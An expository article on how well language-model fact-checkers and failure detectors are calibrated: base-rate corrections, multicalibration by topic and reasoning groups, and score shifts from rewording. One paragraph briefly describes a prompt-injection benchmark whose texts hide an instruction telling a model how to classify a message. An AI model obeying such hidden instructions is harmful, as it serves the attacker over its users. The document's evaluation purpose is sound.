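A proper scoring rule favors accurate probabilities on the claims used in training, but developers usually want to run a verifier on other claims too. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a single model, Jev, on 44 benchmarks without adjusting it to any of them. The company TypeSafe AI had trained Jev with reinforcement learning to give calibrated probabilities. Jev ranked items well on most benchmarks, but its scores were too high on some and too low on others.

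### The test

Guo and colleagues looked for ten kinds of failure in language models' output, including hallucination, deception and compliance with harmful requests. They collected 7,193 items from existing benchmarks. For most items, Jev received the input and output of a small open model and estimated the probability that the output showed the failure. The labels came from each benchmark's own scoring method, which was a fixed rule for 20 benchmarks and a language model judge for 24.

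For the main results, the researchers asked Jev one yes-or-no question per benchmark, built from a template and a short description of the failure. Jev's score is the probability of "yes," so on the hallucination benchmarks a high score means a claim is probably unsupported. Subtracting the score from 1 gives a probability of support, with the same ECE and AUROC. The researchers excluded six benchmarks with fewer than five items in one class, and seven others had no yes-or-no version, which left 31.

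Jev's median AUROC across these 31 benchmarks was 0.886. For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained a simple word-frequency classifier on each benchmark's own labels. Jev, which was given none of those labels, ranked items better than the classifier on 26 of the 31 benchmarks.

Jev's calibration was much worse than its ranking. Its median ECE was 0.168, using ten bins of equal width. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have some ECE by chance, so the researchers estimated how much. They kept Jev's scores but replaced the real labels with random ones, making each item a failure with a probability equal to its score. After 1,000 repetitions per benchmark, the median of this "null" ECE was 0.074. On 24 of the 31 benchmarks, Jev's real ECE was higher than 95 percent of the random results, which would happen on only one or two benchmarks if Jev were calibrated.

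Guo and colleagues conclude from a similar comparison that about half of the ECE is small-sample bias. But subtracting one number from the other probably overstates the role of chance, because random errors add little to a gap that is already large. With the chance part removed, the median squared calibration error was still about 0.18.

When the researchers pooled the items from all 31 benchmarks, ECE fell to 0.047 because scores that were too high on some benchmarks offset scores that were too low on others. A developer who looked only at the pooled result would think Jev was well calibrated, although its probabilities were unreliable on most of the individual benchmarks.

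The lowest ECE in the comparison came from a nearly useless classifier that used only the length of the response. Its median ECE was 0.047 and its AUROC was 0.526. It gave almost every item a score near the base rate.

### The hallucination benchmarks

Jev did somewhat worse at ranking hallucinations than at ranking other failures, with a median AUROC of 0.823 on six benchmarks. The small model was Llama-3.2-3B in all six.

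| Benchmark | Items | Share labeled as failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, set A | 150 | 47% | 0.755 |
| LLM-AggreFact, set B | 150 | 43% | 0.886 |
| SummEdits | 300 | 43% | 0.859 |
| RAGTruth | 300 | 53% | 0.788 |
| LLM-AggreFact, conversations | 148 | 94% | 0.617 |
| RAGTruth, conversations | 116 | 10% | 0.976 |

The first three come closest to testing a factuality verifier. Llama had to decide whether a document supported a claim, and the label recorded whether Llama was wrong. Because Llama accepted 91 to 97 percent of the claims and Jev didn't see Llama's verdicts, Jev effectively had to judge whether the document supported the claim. At a threshold of 0.5, its balanced accuracy on that question was 71 and 78 percent on the two LLM-AggreFact sets and 80 percent on SummEdits, which tests whether edited summaries still match their sources.

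On LLM-AggreFact and SummEdits, Guo and colleagues report an ECE of 0.066 to 0.116, well below the median for all benchmarks. These test sets are so small that even a perfectly calibrated verifier would have an ECE of roughly 0.08 on 150 claims and 0.06 on 300, if its scores were spread evenly over the bins. Chance alone could therefore explain the low end of the range. The result is encouraging, but close to half the claims in each set were unsupported, so it doesn't show whether Jev would stay calibrated where unsupported claims are rare. *MiniCheck* notes that most statements generated by language models are correct.

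The two conversation benchmarks have much more extreme base rates, but they also involve a different task. In the RAGTruth conversations, for example, the label depended on whether Llama adopted a false detail that someone had planted earlier. A different base rate doesn't explain why Jev still put the probability of a failure between 0.61 and 0.78 in one conversation where Llama retracted the detail and admitted its mistake.

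### Correcting for a new base rate

A verifier can be calibrated on one dataset and miscalibrated on another simply because the share of true claims is different. Bayes' rule shows why. Let x be everything the verifier can see about a claim and b the base rate. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid x)}{P(\text{false}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{true})}{P(x\mid\text{false})}\times\frac{b}{1-b}$$

The left side is the odds that the claim is true. The first factor on the right measures how much more often true claims look like x than false ones do. The second is the odds before the verifier has seen the claim. If only the base rate changes, from b to b′, the first factor stays the same, so the corrected score s′ follows from the old score s:

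$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Suppose a developer calibrates a verifier on a dataset where half the claims are true. A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 that a claim is true. In a new dataset where a fifth of the claims are true, the odds before seeing a claim are 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 1, so the developer has to divide the score's odds by 4. That gives odds of 1 to 1, or a corrected score of 0.50.

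| Score where half are true | Corrected, where a fifth are true | Corrected, where nine tenths are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.69 |

The same formula works for a score that measures the probability of failure. If Jev's scores were perfectly calibrated on data where 45 percent of claims are unsupported, a score of 0.80 would mean an 80 percent chance that a claim is unsupported in that data, but only about a 20 percent chance in data where 5 percent of claims are unsupported.

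Without a correction, a change in the base rate can cause a large calibration error. For example, the verifier might give every claim a score of 0.80 or 0.20 and be perfectly calibrated where half the claims are true. In a set of 1,000 claims with 200 true ones, it would score 320 claims at 0.80, of which half are true, and 680 at 0.20, of which 6 percent are true. ECE would rise from 0 to 0.19. AUROC would be 0.80 in both cases, because it depends only on how the scores are distributed among true claims and among false ones.

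The correction is exact only if those two distributions stay the same, meaning that the verifier scores true claims in the new dataset as it scored true claims in the old one, and likewise for false claims. This fails if, for example, the new false claims come from a better language model and contain subtler errors, so that more of them get high scores. If AUROC changes by more than chance would explain, that suggests the assumption is wrong. The two LLM-AggreFact sets in the Jev test have similar base rates, but their AUROCs differ by 0.13, which is probably too much for chance. An unchanged AUROC doesn't prove the assumption is right, since all the scores could have shifted without changing order.

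If the assumption holds and the original scores were calibrated, a developer can estimate the new base rate without labels. The developer starts with a guess, corrects the scores for it, uses the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats. In the example with 1,000 claims, the estimate goes from 0.50 to 0.39 to 0.32 and eventually settles at the correct 0.20.

### How much the base rate explains

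Guo and colleagues attribute Jev's calibration error to a mismatch with each benchmark's base rate. In a slightly larger collection of 48 test sets, Jev's average score typically differed from the base rate, the share of failures, by 0.125, and the median ECE was 0.150. ECE is always at least as large as this difference, so in many of the sets, most of the error probably came from scores that were too high or too low overall.

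But the formula for a new base rate won't necessarily correct a wrong average. On the social bias benchmarks, Jev's average score was 0.35, while 90 percent of the items were labeled as failures. The question put to Jev was whether a model was misbehaving, but the label recorded any stereotypical difference, for instance between a reference letter for a man and one for a woman.

Jev's scores were also too close to 0.5. In a typical test set, the best-fitting correction multiplied the log-odds of every score by 1.58 and added a constant. The multiplication alone turns a score of 0.80 into 0.90. A change in the base rate would explain only the added constant. When the researchers asked the same questions with "yes," "no" and "undetermined" as options, the probabilities of "yes" were too extreme instead.

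The researchers also tried the label-free method of estimating each benchmark's base rate. It requires the base rate at which the original scores were calibrated. They didn't know this rate, so they tried 50 percent and Jev's average score over all the benchmarks, 34 percent. They measured the results with F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are real failures with the share of failures that the model flags. At a threshold of 0.5, the median F1 was 0.706 with the original scores, 0.690 with the correction that assumed 34 percent and 0.571 with the one that assumed 50 percent. Both corrections lowered the median F1, which is good evidence against a simple change in the base rate. The researchers don't report a correction using each benchmark's known base rate, which would have been a fairer test of the formula.

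### What ten labels can do

A few labels were more useful. Guo and colleagues drew ten labeled items at random from each benchmark, chose the threshold with the best F1 on those ten, and measured F1 on the rest. Averaged over 200 draws per benchmark, this raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793. The median was 0.797 with 20 labels, 0.822 with thresholds fitted on half of each benchmark, and 0.849 with the best possible thresholds, chosen using all the labels.

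The benefit depended on where the labels came from. The table leaves out three benchmarks whose labels turned out to be faulty. "Validated" labels either follow from known correct answers or come from a scorer that the researchers checked against human judgments.

| Source of the labels | Benchmarks | ECE (null) | F1 at 0.5 | F1, threshold from ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | 8 | 0.114 (0.059) | 0.721 | 0.684 |
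| Language model as judge | 16 | 0.149 (0.086) | 0.767 | 0.819 |
| Fixed rule, not validated | 4 | 0.243 (0.053) | 0.535 | 0.829 |

Most of the improvement came from the last group, where Jev ranked items very well but rarely scored a failure above 0.5. Fitting a threshold on ten labels slightly lowered F1 on the eight validated benchmarks, which include the two LLM-AggreFact sets and SummEdits. The advice to fit a threshold on ten labels is therefore weakest for the tasks closest to fact-checking. Even thresholds fitted on half the data raised the median F1 across all six hallucination benchmarks only from 0.722 to 0.734.

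F1 can also be high for a useless threshold. In the LLM-AggreFact conversations, where 94 percent of the items are failures, the fitted thresholds reached an F1 of 0.969, the same as flagging every item.

A new threshold changes which items the verifier flags, but not the probabilities or their ECE. Ten labels are too few to correct the probabilities. If a fifth of the claims in a dataset are true, almost half of all samples of ten will contain one or three true claims instead of two. A developer who estimated the base rate from such a sample would correct a score of 0.80 to 0.31 or 0.63 instead of 0.50. With 100 labels, the estimate would typically be off by 4 percentage points, and the corrected score would usually be between 0.43 and 0.56.

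Jev's scores were useful for choosing which decisions to check, even without labels. Keeping only the half of the decisions with scores farthest from 0.5 raised median accuracy from 79 to 93 percent. This selection failed on the social bias benchmarks, where the most confident tenth of decisions were all wrong.

### The effect of the topic

The effect of a topic is hard to isolate because datasets on different topics usually also have different base rates. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compares topics with nearly equal base rates. Five language models wrote biographies of 500 people and facts about 400 other subjects, 100 each of chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. On average, 72 percent of the claims in the biographies and 71 percent of the claims about the other subjects were correct. Yet the average AUROC of the entailment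 score, which measures whether other answers from the same model support a claim, was 0.77 on the biographies and 0.69 on the other subjects.

The base rate can't explain that difference, and the topic may explain only part of it. The researchers found little variation among the four science and geography subjects. They also asked for "some facts" instead of a biography and chose subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles. Either choice could have changed the kinds of errors the models made. For most scoring methods, ECE was rarely below 0.1 on either dataset, so the scores needed adjustment even on biographies.

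Wang and colleagues compared three sets of claims but didn't hold the base rate or difficulty constant. They used the scientific claims in SciFact, the claims in HoVer, which require combining several facts, and the world-knowledge part of FELM. Their method takes the harmonic mean of the model's certainty and the consistency of its explanations, which is low if either one is low. For the consistency score, the model writes some explanations assuming the claim is true and others assuming it is false, and an entailment model measures how much they contradict each other. If a model has learned that Canberra is Australia's capital, its explanations should give the same facts either way.

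| Claims | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of the combined score |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.235 | 0.129 |
| HoVer, with GPT-4o-mini | 0.394 | 0.208 |
| FELM, world knowledge | 0.344 | 0.240 |

The combined score was better calibrated on all three, but it was still off by 13 to 24 percentage points on average. The results for SciFact and HoVer come from different models, so they don't show that scientific claims are easier to calibrate. The scores also measure confidence in a verdict, so a model that stays just as confident on harder claims can have a higher ECE even if the topic itself has no effect.

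### The source of the claims

One comparison in the Jev test varies only the language model that wrote the text. Five people had rated whether responses from several models to the same 39 harmful requests gave real help. Jev's AUROC was 0.987 on responses from dolphin-mixtral, an open model, and 0.928 on those from GPT-3.5. Its agreement with the raters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.87 for dolphin-mixtral and 0.67 for GPT-3.5. Using the best threshold for GPT-3.5 raised its kappa only to 0.69. These were judgments of harm rather than factuality, but a factuality verifier could also perform worse when a chatbot's developer switches to a new model.

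Results from 2024 show a similar variation among document-based fact-checkers. *MiniCheck* used a fixed threshold of 0.5 on all ten datasets then in LLM-AggreFact, because its developers wanted systems that would work on new tasks without adjustment. Earlier researchers had often tuned the threshold for each dataset. The developers also tested tuned thresholds and found "qualitatively similar" results, because most fact-checkers gave scores close to 0 or 1, so a slightly different threshold changed few verdicts. Scores this extreme can be accurate probabilities only if nearly every verdict is right, and the best MiniCheck model had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7 percent.

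That model's balanced accuracy ranged from 59.0 percent on ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions, to 86.2 percent on REVEAL. At a fixed threshold, balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the base rate, so the claims, the documents or the labels must have differed in some other way. All 18 systems in the comparison, including GPT-4, scored between 52 and 60 percent on ExpertQA. The systems may have shared a weakness, or the annotators may have used a different standard of support.

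AlignScore, an older fact-checking model from 2023, gave mixed results too. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) used its score as the probability that retrieved passages support a claim. They call the scores well calibrated and note that many fall between the extremes, often because the passages support a claim only partly or indirectly. But in the tests reported in *MiniCheck*, AlignScore's balanced accuracy was 84.5 percent on one set of long answers and 52.4 percent on summaries of CNN articles, barely better than guessing. A developer would have to check its calibration again before using it on news summaries.

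### The labeling rule

The same scores can have a very high or very low AUROC depending on the labeling rule. One of the prompt injection benchmarks in the Jev test contains texts with a hidden instruction, such as one telling the model to classify a message as spam or not. The official rule counted a failure only if the model followed the instruction and also classified the message correctly. Jev's AUROC under that rule was 0.231, far worse than guessing. When Guo and colleagues relabeled the items by whether the model had followed the instruction at all, the AUROC of the same scores rose to 0.975. Only 7 of the 300 items were negative under the new rule, so the second figure is imprecise, but the reversal is too large to be due to chance.

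In fact-checking, the rule can depend on how the text is divided. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* split Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies into single claims and also into whole sentences. 72 percent of the claims were correct, but only 46 percent of the sentences were, since one wrong detail can make a sentence false. The best AUROC also fell, from 0.80 for claims to 0.68 for sentences, so correcting the scores for the lower base rate wouldn't have been enough.

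The choice between support and truth matters even more. To get from one to the other, Fadeeva and colleagues combine three probabilities:

$$P(\text{true})=P(\text{supported})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{supported})+P(\text{unsupported})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{unsupported})$$

Suppose a claim has a 0.30 probability of being supported, and that 95 percent of similar supported claims and 60 percent of similar unsupported claims are true. The probability that the claim is true is then 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.705. A score of 0.30 would be perfectly calibrated for support but 0.405 too low as a probability of truth.

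Fadeeva and colleagues estimate the two conditional probabilities from the answering model's token probabilities, computed with the retrieved passages for supported claims and without them for unsupported ones. They then fit isotonic regression separately to each group, because the same token probability can correspond to different shares of true claims in the two groups.

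## Calibrating each topic group separately

A verifier can have an overall ECE of zero and still be miscalibrated on every topic. Suppose it scores 1,000 claims at 0.7, half of them about medicine and half about history. If 50 percent of the medical claims and 90 percent of the history claims are true, then 700 are true overall, which matches the score. But 0.7 is 20 percentage points too high for medicine and 20 points too low for history, and no adjustment based on the score alone can correct both errors.

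Scores of 0.5 for the medical claims and 0.9 for the history claims would also have an ECE of zero. They would lower the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17 and raise AUROC from 0.50 to 0.74, because the topic helps tell true claims from false ones.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. If a verifier is multicalibrated for medicine and history, 70 percent of the medical claims it scores at 0.7 are true, and so are 70 percent of the history claims with that score. The groups can overlap, so one claim can count as medical and also as a claim that contains a number. Researchers developed the idea for fairness, with groups such as sex or race. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied it to language models' answers. They measure the error in a group g by the average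 squared gap:

$$K(g)=\sum_v P(\text{score}=v\mid g)\,\bigl(v-P(\text{true}\mid \text{score}=v,\,g)\bigr)^2$$

In the example, K is 0.04 for both topics. Scores count as approximately multicalibrated if, for every group g, K(g) times the group's share of all claims is at most a tolerance α. This allows larger gaps in smaller groups. With α = 0.01, the typical gap can reach 14 percentage points in a group with half the claims, but 71 points in a group with 2 percent of them.

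### Correcting one group at a time

When groups overlap, correcting the scores in one can miscalibrate another, so the standard algorithm, iterative grouped histogram binning, makes one correction at a time. It first rounds all scores to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1. For every combination of group and score, it then squares the gap between the score and the observed share of true claims, and multiplies the result by the share of all claims in that combination. It takes the combination with the largest product, replaces the score there with the observed share of true claims, and repeats until every group is within the tolerance.

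For example, suppose half the claims in each topic contain a number. In medicine, 40 percent of claims with a number and 60 percent of those without are true. In history, the figures are 80 and 100 percent. The groups are medicine, history and claims with a number, and every claim starts with a score of 0.7.

| Round | Claims corrected | Share of all claims | New score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
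| 1 | Medicine, scored 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.1900 |
| 2 | History, scored 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.1700 |
| 3 | With a number, scored 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1675 |
| 4 | With a number, scored 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.1650 |
| 5 | Medicine, scored 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.1625 |
| 6 | History, scored 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.1600 |

The first round calibrated medicine. The third round moved the medical claims with numbers to 0.4 but left the other medical claims at 0.5, although 60 percent of those are true. The algorithm therefore had to correct medicine again in the fifth round. Apart from rounding, every correction lowers the Brier score on the labeled claims used for fitting, so the algorithm must stop after fewer than 4/α² rounds.

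The corrections can make scores worse on new data, because some combinations of group and score contain very few labeled examples. Detommaso and colleagues tested the algorithm on six sets of questions with four language models. Its average Brier score was worse on all six sets than that of ordinary histogram binning, which ignores groups. They then changed the algorithm to correct all scores above or below a cutoff at once, which gives larger samples, and to stop when the Brier score on separate validation data no longer falls. The new version beat histogram binning on five of the six sets, but never by more than about 0.005.

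They also measured K for 16 topics in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The average across topics was 0.091 for the original scores, 0.032 after histogram binning and 0.023 with the improved algorithm. A version of Platt scaling that fits two numbers and uses no groups reached 0.027, so most of the improvement within topics came from correcting the scores as a whole.

*Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) provides somewhat stronger evidence for calibrating by group. It scored individual facts in biographies written by two 7-billion-parameter models. Calibrating without group information greatly reduced the overall calibration error but left some groups poorly calibrated. Adding group information improved calibration even over the whole dataset.

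### Groups based on written reasoning

Grouping answers by how the model reasoned can be useful too, as well as grouping them by topic. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) used reasoning-based groups in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, write out its reasoning and answer questions from MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA (trivia) and PopQA (facts about people and things, many of them obscure). In a separate step, they asked it whether each answer was correct and computed a score from the probabilities it assigned to "True" and "False."

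They clustered the questions by meaning to form 27 to 42 overlapping topic groups per benchmark. For the reasoning groups, a larger model, Gemma4-31B, read only the written reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it. These included whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty, seriously considered more than one answer or revised an earlier claim.

One result closely resembles the example of medicine and history. After calibration by topic, 87 test answers about computer security had scores between 0.7 and 0.8. Their average score was 0.761 and 74.7 percent were correct, so they looked calibrated. But only 50 percent were correct among those where the model had considered several plausible answers, compared with 91 percent among the rest.

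The table gives Brier scores on test questions. The first row, calculated from the model's accuracy on each benchmark, gives the Brier score that a constant score would get.

| Scores | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, equal to the accuracy | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Original | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning, no groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
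| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, histogram binning barely beat a constant score, so the original scores contained little information about which answers were correct. Most of that information came from the groups. Grouping by both topic and reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5 to 15 percent compared with grouping by topic alone. Much simpler reasoning groups, based on the length of the reasoning and counts of words such as "perhaps" and "however," also helped on all four benchmarks, though less.

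The next table shows K within topics, first the mean over all topics and then the worst topic.

| Scores | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.106 / 0.382 | 0.216 / 0.534 | 0.115 / 0.328 | 0.274 / 0.748 |
| Histogram binning, no groups | 0.011 / 0.061 | 0.027 / 0.133 | 0.022 / 0.084 | 0.041 / 0.436 |
| Topic groups | 0.008 / 0.031 | 0.015 / 0.066 | 0.014 / 0.046 | 0.009 / 0.090 |
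| Reasoning groups | 0.010 / 0.029 | 0.018 / 0.092 | 0.017 / 0.057 | 0.032 / 0.192 |
| Both | 0.010 / 0.030 | 0.014 / 0.058 | 0.014 / 0.066 | 0.012 / 0.096 |

The strongest evidence for topic groups comes from PopQA. Histogram binning left one topic with a K of 0.436, which corresponds to a typical gap of 66 percentage points. Calibrating each topic group separately reduced the highest K of any topic to 0.090. On MMLU, the differences between the corrected scores mean little because an average topic had about 160 test answers. With that many answers spread over ten bins, even perfectly calibrated scores would have a K of about 0.01 by chance.

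Calibrating with reasoning groups alone reduced the error within topics on all four benchmarks, although the algorithm never used the topics. Fedorova and colleagues found a likely reason in six MMLU topics. Among answers with original scores above 0.9, histogram binning left the scores too high in all six when the model had expressed uncertainty and too low when it hadn't.

Adding a group can worsen the Brier score. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of items, which are true 100, 0 and 60 percent of the time and start with scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains the first two kinds, the algorithm ends with scores of 1, 0 and 0.2 and a Brier score of 0.13. Adding a group that contains all the items changes the largest available correction, so the algorithm instead raises both scores of 0.2 to 0.8. All three kinds then have the same score,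 and the algorithm stops with a Brier score of 0.32 because the remaining error is within the (very loose) tolerance.

These results apply only indirectly to factuality verifiers, because the scores rated the model's own answers and the groups used the reasoning behind those answers. Someone checking a newspaper article has no record of how its author reasoned. In a smaller experiment that was closer to verification, Qwen3-8B reasoned about whether another model's response was unsafe. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score only from 0.107 to 0.106, or to 0.102 with five extra questions written for safety judgments.

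### Transfer to another benchmark

Fedorova and colleagues also fitted the corrections on one benchmark and tested them on another, in all 12 possible directions. The table gives Brier scores for four of them.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Original score | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both | Both, fitted on the test benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 | 0.112 |
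| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 | 0.109 |
| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 | 0.109 |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 | 0.112 |

Reasoning groups alone did better than reasoning and topic groups combined in 11 of the 12 directions, and the combination always did better than topic groups alone. This makes sense because a question like "Did the model revise an earlier claim?" means the same thing on any benchmark, while clusters of exam subjects are a poor fit for questions about obscure people.

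Even so, transfer worked well only between similar benchmarks. Corrections fitted on PopQA made the MMLU scores worse. When corrections were fitted on MMLU and applied to PopQA, topic groups alone also made the scores worse. Reasoning groups, with or without topic groups, improved the PopQA scores but still did worse than a constant score, which would get 0.166. A base-rate shift probably explains much of this, since Qwen3-8B answered 83 percent of the MMLU questions correctly but only 21 percent of the PopQA questions.

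### Searching for miscalibrated groups

A developer may not know in advance which groups matter. *A CallM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) searches for them with MCGrad, a method based on decision trees. The paper studies pairwise judging, where a language model reads two answers and states how confident it is that a person would prefer the first. The scores estimate preference, so a low calibration error doesn't mean that the preferred answers are true.

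MCGrad receives the judge's confidence and a compressed numerical representation of how the two answers differ. It looks for patterns in these inputs where the confidence is consistently too high or too low, and corrects the scores. The researchers then checked the corrected scores for known biases, including verbosity, the tendency to favor longer answers. For verbosity, they grouped comparisons by whether the first answer was shorter than, as long as, or longer than the second.

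The table shows the calibration error, in percent, in the worst of these groups, using a bin-free measure based on Arrieta-Ibarra et al. "Best other method" gives the lowest error among five methods that target specific biases or leave the scores unchanged.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Original confidence | Best other method | MCGrad | MCGrad, given the bias groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 22.5 | 19.3 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
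| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 16.2 | 10.1 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 16.1 | 10.7 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| MTBench | 709 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 13.5 | 12.3 |

The search found most of the verbosity error on the larger datasets without information about which answer was longer. Naming the groups reduced the error further on all five datasets. With only 709 comparisons, neither version reduced the error much.

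MCGrad also had a lower verbosity error than temperature scaling, Platt scaling and two methods that used clusters of similar comparisons as groups. On every dataset, its error was at least 27 percent lower than that of the best of these four methods. The researchers suggest that clusters of similar text are unlikely to separate comparisons by relative length. Topic groups could similarly fail to separate a factuality verifier's errors if those errors depend on something other than the topic.

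### Labels and missing groups

Calibrating each topic separately takes many more labels. Histogram binning needs about 1,000 labels for a single group, so 20 topics would need about 20,000. If a developer has 10,000 labels and only 100 of them belong to a topic, the corrected scores for that topic will typically be off by 14 percentage points.

An option that needs fewer labels is to fit a single number for each group and add it to the log-odds of every score in that group. This makes the average score correct in each group, though not necessarily at each score level. In tests by Detommaso and colleagues, a method of this kind had about the same Brier scores as their improved algorithm, so it is a sensible choice when labels are scarce.

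*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate filtering threshold for each group of documents to limit how often a false claim gets through. The limit is guaranteed even for small groups, but their thresholds are stricter, so the filter discards more true claims.

None of these methods ensures calibration for a group that is missing from the fitting data. Data on medicine and history provide no basis for correcting a legal claim scored at 0.7. If a clustering model assigns the claim to the nearest known topic, the score becomes 0.5 or 0.9 because of a correction fitted to other kinds of claims. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantees apply only to prompts like those in the calibration data and not to adversarial ones.

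No published study appears to have grouped claims by wording style. Detommaso and colleagues suggest asking whether a prompt is ambiguous, but the groups they list cover subjects and types of reasoning. The word counts that Fedorova and colleagues used describe the model's reasoning, and the verbosity groups are based on the relative lengths of two answers. A developer could easily sort claims into hedged and unhedged ones, for example, and calibrate each group. Even if both groups were calibrated, though, rewording a claim without changing its meaning could move it to the other group and change its score.

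## How rewording a claim shifts the score

A verifier's score can change when someone rewords a claim, even if the facts and the evidence stay the same. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* measures this for scientific claims that models check against tables and figures. Cautious wording raised the average score in all 11 models, whether or not the evidence supported the claim, but most verdicts stayed the same.

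### The rewriting experiment

The test used 788 claims, each with two images. One is the original table or figure, which supports the claim, and the other is an altered copy that refutes it. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, reworded every claim in five styles, with instructions not to change any facts. The table shows how it reworded the statement that 46.6% of participants were primary school graduates.

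| Style | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Correct any errors | 46.6% of participants were primary-school graduates |
| Fluency | Make the text read more smoothly | 46.6% of the participants had completed primary school |
| Academic | Match the style of a named AI conference | 46.6% of participants had completed primary education |
| Persuasive | Make the text more convincing to reviewers | Notably, 46.6% of the cohort were primary-school graduates |
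| Cautious | Soften strong claims | approximately 46.6% of participants had completed primary school |

In a separate test, gpt-oss-120b inserted one word into each claim and changed nothing else. The word came from a list of either 39 cautious words, such as "seemingly," or 114 decorative words, such as "notably."

Each of the 11 models then judged every claim ten times, and a claim's score from a model was the share of those runs that ended in "support." An average rise of 0.05 equals one extra "support" run on half the claims. The next table gives the range of average changes across the models.

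| Rewording | Change on supported claims | Change on refuted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −0.011 to +0.014 | −0.013 to +0.026 |
| Persuasive | −0.065 to −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.010 |
| Cautious | +0.018 to +0.062 | +0.024 to +0.090 |
| One cautious word | +0.004 to +0.025 | +0.014 to +0.037 |

Fluency edits also had little effect, lowering the score on supported claims by at most 0.024. The cautious shift doesn't seem specific to gpt-oss-120b, because a smaller test with a different rewriter gave similar results.

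Rewording mostly had little effect on accuracy. On a strict measure that requires the right verdict for both images, cautious wording significantly lowered the accuracy of only two models. Gemma-4-31B fell from 61.0 to 55.7 percent and InternVL3-8B from 20.8 to 13.5 percent. The researchers explain that most scores were close to 0 or 1, so a small shift rarely crossed the threshold of 0.5. Individual verdicts changed more than overall accuracy did. Cautious wording changed between 4 and 16 percent of them, depending on the model and the label, and even grammar edits changed 3 to 12 percent. Some of these verdicts would have changed without any rewording, since the ten runs are random.

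Steady accuracy is also of little value if the model hardly uses the evidence. InternVL3-2B, for example, gave supported claims an average score of 0.84 and refuted claims 0.81.

### Did the meaning change?

Part of the shift may be rational. If a table shows 46.4%, the claim "46.6%" is false, but "approximately 46.6%" is arguably true. A vaguer version of a claim is true whenever the precise version is, so it can't be less probable. Likewise, a stronger version can't be more probable. One persuasive rewrite changed "excelled" at writing tasks to "attains peak performance" and described a "decline" as marked, and Qwen3-VL-8B's score for the claim fell from 0.9 to 0.

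Four of the researchers checked a sample of rewrites and found the meaning unchanged in 81.8 percent of their 391 judgments. This share was 78.1 percent for cautious rewrites and 74.5 percent for persuasive ones. The four often disagreed about which claims had changed, with individual researchers seeing a change in 4.7 to 32.7 percent of cases.

The share of cautious rewrites found to preserve the meaning is also too high. The sample left out rewrites with a hedge just before a number, unit or comparison, which made up 26.3 percent of all cautious rewrites. The annotators' guidelines counted "approximately" before a number as a change of meaning. If all the omitted rewrites changed the meaning, only about 58 percent of cautious rewrites preserved it.

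Leaving out the rewrites with hedged numbers barely reduced the shift. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell from 0.062 to 0.055 on supported claims and from 0.045 to 0.044 on refuted ones. So hedged numbers aren't the main cause, but other changes of meaning could be. If a fifth of the remaining rewrites changed the meaning and their scores rose by 0.27 on average, they would account for the whole 0.055 shift. A comparison limited to rewrites that annotators judged equivalent would help settle this, but the researchers don't report one.

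### What the shift does to ECE

Suppose the average score of a group of claims exceeds the share that are true by g, where g is negative if the scores are too low. If rewording adds δ to every score without changing which claims are true, the calibration gap changes from |g| to |g + δ|. Raising the scores therefore worsens calibration where they were too high and improves it where they were too low, as long as the increase doesn't overshoot.

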